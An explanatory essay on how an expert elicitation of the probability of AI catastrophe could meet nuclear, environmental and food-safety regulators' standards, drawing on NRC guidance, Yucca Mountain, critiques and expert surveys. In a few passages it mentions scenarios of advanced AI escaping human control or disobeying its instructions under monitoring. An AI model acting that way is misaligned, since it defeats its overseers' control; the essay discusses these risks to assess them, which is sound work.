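# What an AI catastrophe risk assessment would need to meet regulatory standards for expert judgement

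## What is expert elicitation, and what do regulators require of it?

Expert elicitation is a structured, documented process for obtaining experts' judgements about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. Regulators of nuclear power, air pollution and food safety use it when a decision depends on a number that is hard to measure, such as the rate at which a valve in a reactor's cooling system fails, or the number of deaths that fine particles in the air cause each year. The method emerged from decision theory in the 1950s. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used it since the late 1970s, mostly in its work on air pollutants, according to EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011).

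The probability of an AI catastrophe is a number of this kind. AI catastrophe here means harm caused by AI above a severity threshold that the assessors fix in advance, with human extinction as the extreme case. There is no series of past cases from which to compute a frequency, so any figure for the probability is somebody's judgement. Whether a regulator could treat that judgement as evidence depends partly on how people produced it, and regulators have written a good deal about that process.

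### Subjective probability

The probability of red on a roulette wheel is the share of spins that land on red over many spins. Rare events don't happen often enough to measure a frequency this way. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255, November 2024) interprets probability this way for events whose frequency nobody can observe.

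Two experts can look at the same evidence and hold different subjective probabilities without either making a mistake. But each expert's probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives an event a 5 per cent chance of happening by 2040, for example, cannot give it 8 per cent by 2035. Experts can also be tested on calibration, which is how well their probabilities match what happens. About one in ten of the statements to which a well-calibrated person assigns 10 per cent turn out true. Testing this takes many statements, because a single forecast of 10 per cent is consistent with the event either happening or not.

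When the unknown is a quantity, such as a failure rate, the expert gives a distribution, for instance as a range that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability. People tend to make these ranges too narrow. The NRC staff cite a finding that ranges people were 90 per cent sure of captured only 30 to 60 per cent of the right answers. *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), published by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), says in its abstract that unaided expert judgement about uncertain quantities is "often biased". A formal method is meant to reduce that bias, though nobody claims that it removes it. The NRC staff concede that just warning experts about their biases seems to have little effect.

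### Surveys, contests and committees

A survey also collects experts' opinions, but it asks many people the same question separately and counts the answers, whereas an elicitation uses far fewer people. In three trial projects, the NRC staff found that workshops became less effective and hard to manage with more than six or seven experts giving judgements. The experts in an elicitation work from the same evidence, present and defend their estimates to one another, and may revise them. Simply gathering individual opinions would not meet the NRC's principles. The NRC staff also adopt the EPA's point that the fraction of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If a tenth of researchers expect a catastrophe, it does not follow that the chance of one is 10 per cent. The same problem affects elicitation, since the results from a panel of six depend heavily on who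 is chosen.

Forecasting contests also differ from elicitation in how their results can be checked. The organisers pick questions that will have an answer by a known date and score the entrants when it arrives. Entrants need not explain their reasoning. Elicitation is mostly for questions whose answers will come too late to help, if they come at all. The NRC staff write that a good judgement is accurate, precise and complete, but that nobody can demonstrate any of this for the question at hand, because nobody knows the true answer. They offer the process by which the experts reached their judgement in place of a demonstration. A regulator who accepts an elicited probability therefore has good grounds for thinking that the experts worked carefully, but the number could still be badly wrong.

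Expert elicitation most closely resembles the work of a committee writing a consensus report, whose members revise a text until all of them can sign it. The history of earthquake studies best shows why regulators wanted something else. In the 1980s, teams at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, estimated the seismic hazard at nuclear reactor sites in the eastern United States. Both relied on experts to interpret essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) report in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* that reviewers attributed the difference, in general, to how each team had combined its experts' opinions. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the same industry institute later sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to set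 out how such studies should be run.

SSHAC distinguished four kinds of agreement among experts. They might all believe in the same value, or in the same probability distribution. They might agree only that a composite distribution represents them as a group, or that it represents the scientific community. The committee thought that agreement on a single value or distribution was hard to reach and often artificial, because people give in to social pressure or get tired. It told analysts to aim instead for a distribution that represents the scientific community. Members of an elicitation panel can therefore still disagree when the process ends, which is harder for members of a consensus committee.

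The NRC says an elicitation should represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. Roughly, the center is the central estimate, the body is where most of the weight lies, and the range includes outlying views that are still technically defensible. Suppose six experts put the chance of some event at 0.1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 30 per cent. The average is about 6.5 per cent, which is higher than five of the estimates and far below the sixth. A decision-maker who saw only the average would not learn that four of the six experts gave estimates between 1 and 5 per cent, or that one thinks the event is much more likely than the others do.

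The people who lead the elicitation must do more than draw a curve through the six numbers. They must also ask whether the panel represents the field, and include in the distribution any respectable school of thought that nobody on the panel holds. The NRC staff pass on advice to remind participants at every session that they are building a community distribution, not looking for the right answer. Even a faultless elicitation will therefore reproduce a mistake that the whole community shares.

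### The guidance and its legal force

Most of what regulators have written about elicitation is advice. The NRC publishes a series of reports by its staff and contractors under the label NUREG, and a notice at the front of one of them, NUREG-2255, states that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders.

Kotra and colleagues wrote the earlier report, NUREG-1563, for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy needed to predict how the site would behave over thousands of years. They state that the department did not have to follow the guidance and could use other methods if these gave a sufficient basis for a licence. But an applicant who left out a step could expect the NRC staff to want more information before accepting the results for review. Following every step did not guarantee that the staff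 or a licensing board would believe the conclusions.

The SSHAC guidelines come closest to being a requirement. The current version, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018; NUREG-2213), describes itself as an acceptable framework for carrying out the earthquake hazard recommendations in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208. Using it is not a legal duty, but an applicant has an obvious reason to prefer a method that the regulator has already called acceptable. The guidelines define four levels of study, and higher levels require more people, workshops and money.

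The EPA's 2011 paper has a weaker status. It gives the opinions of a task force, whose members wrote that it "does not present official EPA guidelines or policy" because they had not formally sought the views of a range of stakeholders inside and outside the agency. EFSA, by contrast, issued its document as guidance for risk assessments of food and animal feed. In *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, a report written under contract to EFSA, Sahlin (2024) describes the process as systematic, documented and reviewable, and as producing probability distributions from groups of experts.

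### Seven principles and ten steps

NUREG-2255 is the most useful of these documents for a subject like AI, because the NRC staff wrote it for fields that have no elicitation guidance of their own. (A regulator might still judge the method unsuitable for AI catastrophe.) NUREG-2255 begins with seven principles that apply to projects of any size.

The first principle is representation, which means that the panel should be an adequate sample of the technical community and include leading figures who know where their colleagues agree and differ. The second is independent intellectual ownership. Panel members are personally responsible for the results, speak from their own knowledge and not for an employer or funder, and keep some independence from each other to avoid groupthink. Third, they should be free of conflicts of interest as far as practical, and should disclose even apparent ones at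 the outset. The fourth principle, breadth, requires them to evaluate data and models across the whole range that the community uses. The fifth is interaction and integration, which means that experts consider one another's evidence before settling on their own interpretations, and that somebody combines the individual judgements into a final result. The last two are a structured process, to reduce bias, and transparency about data, models, procedure, results and limitations.

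Independence and interaction pull against each other. People who spend three days in a room together influence one another, and not always through evidence. The NRC staff's answer lies in the order of the work. The panel examines the evidence before anyone offers an estimate, each expert then gives and defends an individual judgement without pressure to converge, and the combining comes afterwards. The ten steps build this in:

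1. Define the elicitation. The project team states the problem, the use to which the answer will go, and the "boundary conditions", which are the assumptions under which all the judgements hold.
2. Form the expert panel. Some members make judgements, while others supply data or lead the process.
3. Develop the project plan, with tasks, schedule, deliverables and points at which the team reports to the people who will use the result.
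4. Assemble the dataset and send it to everyone. Experience from past projects suggests at least a month before the first workshop, but after an initial training session on bias, so that experts do not fix on an early impression.
5. Make sure that the experts understand the questions, and refine the questions if they do not. In one trial project, several experts who had to say how likely condition X was to lead to Y thought they had to say how often X occurs. One of them never caught on, and the leader left that person's judgement out.
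6. Train the experts in probability and bias, and try the procedure on a small scale.
7. Elicit the judgements. One workshop deals with data and models only. In a second, each expert presents an estimate with its reasons, takes questions from the others and may change it.
8. Integrate the judgements. The leaders draft a combined distribution, and a third workshop lets the panel probe it.
9. Document the process and results, including the data that the panel considered and did not use.
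10. Conduct participatory peer review. This runs alongside all the other steps, so that independent reviewers can object while there is still time to change something.

A formal elicitation should include all ten, though a team with little money may merge workshops or give one person two roles. In one of the NRC's own trials, a project on leaks between reactor systems, the team appointed no formal reviewer. Instead, an NRC employee who had helped write the guidance reviewed the work informally.

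The ten steps largely rework the nine that Kotra and colleagues set out in 1996, with two important differences. In the older procedure, interviewers elicit judgements in private sessions with each expert or team, while the newer one relies on workshops. The nine steps also don't include peer review. Kotra and colleagues regarded review as a separate activity, in which outsiders judge whether a finished or proposed answer is sound, whereas an elicitation produces the answer.

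The EPA task force offers a shorter and looser list of seven good practices: a clear definition of the problem; an appropriate structure for it; appropriate staff to run the elicitation and select the experts; a protocol and training in it, with some thought about group processes and about methods of combining judgements "if appropriate"; procedures to verify the judgements; clear and transparent documentation; and peer review appropriate for the situation. The word "appropriate" occurs four times in the original list, which leaves many decisions to whoever runs the study. The task force even leaves open whether to combine the experts' judgements, which the NRC staff treat as a separate step.

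### Where the requirements for an AI assessment come from

An assessment of AI catastrophe would need seven things in particular: a standing panel, disclosed conflicts of interest, outcomes and horizons fixed in advance, calibration questions, written rationales, independent review and regular updating. A horizon is the date by which an outcome must have happened to count. Regulators support some of the seven more strongly than others.

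| Requirement | Who asks for it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | Nobody; Kotra and colleagues and NRC have the team form a panel for each project | Absent |
| Disclosed conflicts of interest | Kotra and colleagues; NRC | Recommended, with public disclosure by each expert; not named in the EPA list |
| Outcomes and horizons fixed in advance | Kotra and colleagues; NRC; EPA | Clear definition recommended; NRC allows later changes by agreement; no separate rule on horizons |
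| Calibration questions | NRC, for training | Recommended as practice; used to weight experts in some protocols; not a condition |
| Written rationales | Kotra and colleagues; NRC; EPA | Recommended by all three |
| Independent review | NRC; EPA | A full step for NRC; "appropriate" review for EPA; not among the nine steps of 1996 |
| Updating | Kotra and colleagues; NRC; Ake and colleagues | Recommended when new information warrants it; no fixed timetable |

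Written rationales have the firmest support. Kotra and colleagues and the NRC staff both want each expert's judgement and reasoning on record, and both want experts who are willing to be named. Naming experts was a change from the NRC's large study of severe reactor accidents, finished in 1990, in which experts could stay anonymous.

The regulators ask for little on calibration questions, which are questions whose answers the assessors know or will soon learn. The NRC staff recommend such exercises during training, and report that they helped engineers who were uneasy about turning beliefs into numbers. But an expert who does badly still has the same say in the result. Some protocols give more weight to experts who perform better, an approach that the NRC staff associate with Roger Cooke's 1991 work. The staff mention it among the ways of combining judgements but do not adopt it, and they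 list whether the NRC should ever weight experts unequally as future work. Kotra and colleagues include training in probability among their nine steps but say nothing there about testing experts on known answers. The EPA task force's list includes "procedures to verify expert judgments", which could perhaps cover such a test, but it does not name one.

It is easier to understand why regulators don't ask for a standing panel. They developed these procedures for reactors, earthquakes and buried waste, where a study can stay useful for years, and they deal with change by reopening the study. Under NUREG-1563, the applicant should re-examine the results if new data could alter the experts' opinions. Under NUREG-2255, the panel should say, where it can, how long its judgement will hold and what would call for a revision. With AI, such information arrives every few months, and a team that had to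 recruit and train a new panel each time would probably never catch up. That is a good practical argument for a standing panel, but regulators have not made it. An AI assessment could follow all ten steps the NRC staff recommend without a standing panel or scored calibration questions, so including them would go beyond the staff's recommendations.

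## Would a regulator accept expert elicitation on AI catastrophe at all?

Regulators' advice on expert elicitation also sets conditions for when to use it, so a project can fail before anyone recruits a panel. Applying those conditions to AI takes some interpretation. AI catastrophe easily meets several of them, but it is doubtful whether anyone knows enough to answer the question and whether the people affected would accept the answer.

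### The entry conditions

The NRC staff set three general conditions for using expert elicitation. It must inform a decision or a model that supports one, the existing information must be sparse or uncertain, and the elicitation must improve the decision enough to justify its cost and delay. Even then, the staff prefer data if someone can collect it, and they warn against choosing elicitation just to save money.

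Kotra and colleagues asked for less in the nuclear waste programme, where any one of four circumstances was reason enough to consider a formal elicitation: nobody could reasonably obtain the data, the uncertainties were large and mattered to compliance, more than one conceptual model fitted the data, or someone had to judge whether a simplifying assumption was cautious enough. The EPA task force drew up the longest list, with five conditions in favour of elicitation and seven against, and paid the most attention to politics. The table merges the three lists and applies them to AI.

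| Condition | Who sets it | Does AI catastrophe meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a decision to inform | NRC | Yes, once a regulator names one, such as whether a developer may publish a model for anyone to download |
| Data are missing or would come too late | NRC; EPA; Kotra and colleagues | Yes for the catastrophe itself, no for many of the steps towards it |
| Credible evidence or models conflict | NRC; EPA; Kotra and colleagues | Yes, though little evidence constrains the models |
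| The problem is more technical than political | EPA | Partly |
| Suitable experts exist | NRC; EPA | Disputed |
| Stakeholders would accept the findings | EPA | Doubtful |
| No easier method would do | NRC; EPA | Yes for the overall probability, no for anything that a test can measure |
| The result is worth the money and time | NRC; EPA | Depends on the decision |

A regulator could measure a good deal about what might lead to a catastrophe. An experiment can show how much a model helps a novice with the early stages of making a pathogen. There are also statistics on cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report on a survey of AI experts, successful forecasters and the public, cites losses reported to the FBI of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Where such evidence can be obtained, the NRC staff's preference for data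 means commissioning the measurements before eliciting expert judgment.

The problem can be more technical or more political, depending on which question the experts have to answer. How much risk to accept for the benefits of AI is a question of values, and the EPA task force suggests methods other than expert elicitation for such questions, such as multi-criteria decision-making. The chance of a catastrophe is a question of fact, but it depends heavily on what governments and companies do, including what they do after reading the assessment.

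This makes it hard to say what the probability refers to. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because without human activity there is no AI, and developers work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. An elicitation could instead ask for a separate probability under each of several stated assumptions, which is the purpose of the NRC's boundary conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar in May and June 2026. It asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would die by the end of it. The median expert put this at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. These conditional answers are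 clearer than a single number, but a regulator still has to decide which scenario to plan for.

The EPA task force describes an encouraging precedent for stakeholder acceptance. In 1974, analysts used elicitation to forecast the possible microbial impact of a landing on Mars, a subject with no history and no prospect of data. The task force thinks this may have worked because the exercise was technical and concerned few people. By contrast, AI developers, their customers, their critics and several governments all have a stake in the probability of an AI catastrophe, and many have already taken a position on it. Where knowledge is scant, the task force suggests having experts rank scenarios instead of assigning numbers, which may look more precise than anyone can defend.

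### Does anyone have the relevant expertise?

M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University has run expert elicitations on climate and energy since the 1990s, but argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that on some topics no expert has the knowledge to make an informed prediction. Morgan's talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, based partly on that paper, gives this as the first of three cautions. People can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for predicting it. Morgan's doubts grow as a question depends less on what natural or social science and well-validated models can settle, and more on how individuals and societies behave.

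Morgan accepts elicitation about unprecedented events if some body of knowledge connects what the experts know to what they have to predict. His own elicitations include a 2013 study of the likely cost of small modular reactors and a 2007 study of the probability that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards, will collapse. No instrument has ever recorded such a collapse, but oceanographers have physical theory and simulations to reason from.

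AI catastrophe meets this condition only in part. Researchers who train AI models know how those models behave in tests, and biosecurity specialists know which steps in making a weapon are difficult. Neither group has any obvious advantage in predicting whether a company would withdraw a profitable system after a warning, or whether two rival governments would agree to restrain themselves. Most accounts of AI catastrophe include decisions like these. The EPA task force similarly says that a problem should not be too complex for experts to apply their expertise. A panel could cover more subjects than one person, but adding a political scientist helps only if political scientists can predict such decisions, which Morgan doubts. Some people do forecast political events well, but showing that their skill carries over to this question would require a way to test it.

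Morgan also insists that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for research. The paper's abstract reserves it for cases where even the best available research will leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. AI probably meets that condition, because governments are likely to face decisions about powerful models long before there is a settled science of how they fail. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

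### The argument that the numbers have no basis

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most direct case against using such probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or subjective judgement.

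Induction needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer, for example, has thousands of comparable drivers. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They admit that no reference class is ever plainly correct and that the difference is one of degree, but they think AI is far beyond the point where induction stops working.

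Deduction needs a model that people trust, such as the one for asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often a huge one should occur from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some assumptions from physics, suggest how much dust an impact would need to raise to ruin agriculture worldwide. A sceptic can inspect the basis for the estimate, even though nobody has observed a civilisation-ending impact. For AI, the nearest equivalents are calculations that assume a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. Those assumptions are much weaker, and they don't address loss of control.

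That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their evidence is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among forecasters with strong track records, the median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor found few quantitative models in the participants' written reasons and much ordinary speculation, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster.

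They also make an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, particularly if the policy burdens some people more than others, as a ban on releasing models openly would. If the justification is a probability that nobody can explain, people who lose by the policy can reasonably reject it. The authors limit this objection to public policy and do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They also think that forecasts of AI milestones could be useful to governments if the questions were less ambiguous.

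Much of this applies more to surveys and tournaments than to elicitation as regulators practise it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that subjective estimates let forecasters avoid explaining themselves, but in an elicitation each expert must give reasons and defend them before other experts. They also ask that forecasts come with a clear account of the process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for publishing one. But a better process doesn't answer their main objection. If no evidence connects present AI systems to extinction, three well-run workshops won't supply it. The NRC staff say much the same about their own method, which evaluates and integrates existing knowledge "to the extent that the knowledge base exists".

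The legitimacy argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions, so they examine only the ways forecasts might be too high. Nuclear regulation puts it on the applicant. The Department of Energy had to give the NRC reasonable assurance that its repository would be safe, and gaps in the evidence counted against the department. If developers needed a licence to release a model, the lack of a basis for any probability would also count against them, since they could not show that the risk was low. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have little basis for saying that restrictions on AI would probably increase it.

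*AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by the same authors, moves away from probabilities. Published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, it does not try to quantify them and makes reducing uncertainty a goal of policy. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 essay for the same institute, argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated harm. It recommends resilience, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whatever the probability of catastrophe is, so a government that took only these measures would have less need for expert elicitation. A government considering a licensing scheme would need some view of the risk, even if only an implicit one.

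### The Yucca Mountain precedent

Regulators have already dealt with elicited probabilities for events that nobody has seen, and this is the best reply to the sceptics. According to NRC staff, the Department of Energy used expert elicitation to support the probability of volcanic events in its licence application for Yucca Mountain.

The 1996 study estimated how likely rising magma was to cut through the buried waste, because geologically young volcanoes lie near the site. The department's contractors recruited ten earth scientists, ran workshops and field trips for them, and interviewed each one separately. Each expert assessed where and how often volcanic events occur in the region, and the contractors weighted all ten equally. The mean annual probability was about 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90 per cent range from roughly 5 in 10 billion to 5 in 100 million. The department later commissioned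 an update, which used new magnetic surveys and drilling and gave a somewhat higher mean.

This result helps the case for AI in two ways. The top of the range was about 90 times the bottom, so a wide spread does not by itself make an elicited probability useless to a regulator. The spread in the 2022 tournament is similar in size, although it measures disagreement between people, which is a different kind of quantity. The number also mattered to a decision, because the rules for the site allowed the department to leave out events with less than about one chance in 100 million per year, and the mean was just above that threshold. No AI regulator has such a threshold for catastrophe, which makes it harder to say what an elicited figure would change.

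The NRC was more critical of the department's wider use of elicitation. Kotra and colleagues recall that in 1989 the NRC staff criticised the department's plan for studying the site because it relied too heavily on expert judgement in place of data and analysis. The staff later criticised how the department had run two elicitations and how it had used the results. They worried that the department would use expert panels as an excuse not to drill more holes. But the staff did not reject the method. The NRC's licensing boards had already admitted expert opinion on reactor risks for which data were scarce or unreliable, and the rules for the repository stated that nobody could prove, in the ordinary sense, how it would perform over thousands of years. The NRC suspended the licensing proceeding in 2011, so no board ruled on the volcanic figure.

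How far the analogy holds depends partly on the evidence available to the experts. The volcanologists had never seen magma enter a waste repository, but they could date the old lava, map the volcanoes and count past eruptions. They also agreed on much of the physics. They disagreed about questions such as which eruptions to count as separate events and where the active zone ended. These choices greatly affect the estimate, but the geological record limits how far apart reasonable people can be. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the estimate had an inductive basis in past eruptions and a deductive basis in physics, and expert judgement filled the gaps.

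An AI panel would have neither a record of catastrophes nor an agreed model of how one would happen. Kotra and colleagues recommended considering elicitation where several models are consistent with the available data. AI meets that condition, but the data rule out so few models that this is little help. A model in which advanced AI escapes human control and one in which it remains an ordinary tool can both fit the evidence so far. AI developers also respond to regulation, unlike magma. Yucca Mountain therefore shows that elicitation can be used without a past case, but it gives much less support to eliciting a probability when evidence about related cases is missing as well.

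### A headline figure, its components or no elicitation

A regulator can elicit the overall probability of catastrophe, elicit only the component quantities for which there is evidence, or not use expert elicitation at all.

Under the EPA task force's list, a regulator could reasonably decline to elicit expert judgement if stakeholders would not find the results legitimate or if the information is not critical to the decision. But officials who refuse numbers will use words instead, and people interpret those words differently. Morgan describes an exercise in which senior members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board put numbers on the words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude between members, and some members' range for "likely" overlapped with others' range for "not likely". Narayanan and Kapoor argue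 that people misread numbers too, citing Lina Khan, who described a 15 per cent chance of doom as an optimistic view when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. That is a fair point, but Khan's number at least let other people see how far they disagreed with her.

A headline probability would probably qualify under the 1996 conditions, since it needs to meet only one of them. It would be less likely to satisfy the EPA's list, and reviewers would see from the experts' reasons how little evidence supported the figure. A regulator would most likely accept the figure for review but give it little weight, certainly too little to justify an expensive restriction by itself. It might still be of some use as a summary of how worried informed people are, provided nobody presented it as a measurement.

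The case for eliciting components is much better, and it is closer to what nuclear regulators usually do. The NRC's experts have mostly estimated inputs to a larger risk model, such as the frequency of coolant leaks or the probability that an operator makes a mistake. NRC staff suggest using ordinary statistics for some inputs and saving elicitation for those with little data. For AI, the inputs might include the chance that a monitoring system detects a model disobeying its instructions, or the rate of AI-assisted attacks on power grids. Elicitation may also suit less extreme harms. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62 per cent and the median successful forecaster 70 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, experts and successful forecasters had differed by a factor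 of eight on extinction. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, and agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right, but experts do seem to agree more about harms of this size.

Eliciting components separately has a serious drawback, because AI has no accepted model for combining them into the probability of a catastrophe. A reactor analyst puts elicited failure rates into a model of the plant that other engineers accept, and uses it to calculate the probability of an accident. A panel on AI risk could produce sound estimates for half a dozen components without establishing how they combine or whether society would recover from the harm. A regulator who needed the overall probability would have to rely on someone's judgement for both, with the same lack of evidence that made the headline figure doubtful.

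## Which outcomes and time horizons should the experts be asked about?

The experts all have to answer the same question, whether a regulator elicits the overall probability of an AI catastrophe or only some of its components. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is too vague, because one expert may have human extinction in mind and another a financial crash. If the first answers 1 per cent and the second 40 per cent, they may still agree on how likely each event is.

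### The clairvoyance test

The EPA task force recommends the clairvoyance test, which comes from a 1990 book by Morgan and the decision analyst Max Henrion. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it means. The task force's example is an elicitation about lung damage from ozone. Because "mild" and "moderate" damage could mean almost anything, the analysts defined mild lesions as those that only something like an electron microscope can detect, and moderate lesions as those visible to the naked eye. The toxicologists on the panel readily understood these definitions.

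A clairvoyant could not answer the question without first knowing how bad a catastrophe has to be. Deaths are the easiest harm to count, so the threshold could be 1 million deaths within a year of the start of the event. Without the time limit, it would be unclear whether a slow rise in mortality over decades counts.

Defining which deaths AI caused is harder. Suppose an AI system misreads radar data, a government launches missiles because of it, and 5 million people die. The AI was necessary for the disaster, but so were the missiles and the officials who believed the warning. This case counts if the rule is that the deaths would not have happened without AI, but probably doesn't if AI has to be the main cause. The panel needs to pick a rule, though neither is uniquely correct. The first is easier to apply, but it may include too many disasters once AI is part of ordinary infrastructure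 and contributes a little to most large ones. Counting only the additional deaths due to AI reduces this problem.

The question also needs an end date, a list of the policies that the experts should assume, and somebody to rule on whether the event happened. A version with all of these might read:

> Assume that the AI laws in force in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China on 1 January 2027 remain in force without major change. What is the probability that an event beginning between that date and 31 December 2040 will kill, within a year of its start, at least 1 million people who would have survived if no general-purpose AI system had contributed to it?

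A committee named in advance would decide the answer within a year of the deadline. "Major change" and "general-purpose" still need definitions, and other parts of the question probably need clarifying too.

The committee should judge whether the event happened, but the experts should predict the event, not the committee's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on a discussion forum, quotes the question: what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events? The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate could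 still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The question passes the clairvoyance test, since a clairvoyant would know how the panel will vote, but it is about the panel's votes rather than the pace of progress. The institute later corrected the wording of its report.

### What rewording did to researchers' answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly, and its surveys show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. About 15 per cent of the people it contacted took part. The table shows four of the versions, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

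| What the researchers had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that the long-run impact of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming someone builds it | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

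Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median was twice the median for all of them, as it had been in 2022. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, although no researcher saw both questions and so none contradicted themselves. The last row assumes that human-level AI exists and covers any extremely bad outcome, so one would expect a higher figure than in the first row, but the mean is much lower. Perhaps having to divide 100 per cent among good and bad outcomes reminded the researchers of the good ones.

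Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference to the researchers' answers. They may think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the date.

Wording mattered even more for forecasts of AI's progress. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Respondents who were asked for the year in which this chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples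 of other low-probability events.

These answers are now dated. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a paper from November that asked 241 AI models the extinction question, still used the 2023 round as its benchmark for human researchers.

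*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University using a modified version of the question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. This audience was self-selected and answered more than two years later, in ranges instead of exact numbers, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. Nobody can tell how much each of these differences affected the answers. A panel that wants to show a trend therefore has to keep its old wording, even after someone thinks of a better one, or ask both versions for a while.

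### A severity scale in use

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took more care over severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

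For each risk, the experts each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an equivalent in one of eight other kinds of harm, such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before ("business as usual"), and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. The table gives the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome for some of the risks.

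| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10 per cent under business as usual, and five did so with mitigations. None fell below 5 per cent.

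The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion. Six experts who thought aloud while testing the questionnaire before the study objected that this was too low compared with the rest of the scale. Some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year, according to an estimate of the cost of cybercrime that Saeri and colleagues cite, so the old threshold would have counted things that happen every year as catastrophes. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, which is also closer to the usual minimum in research on global catastrophes. The level below still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. The researchers accepted this gap because a sixth level would have made the task harder.

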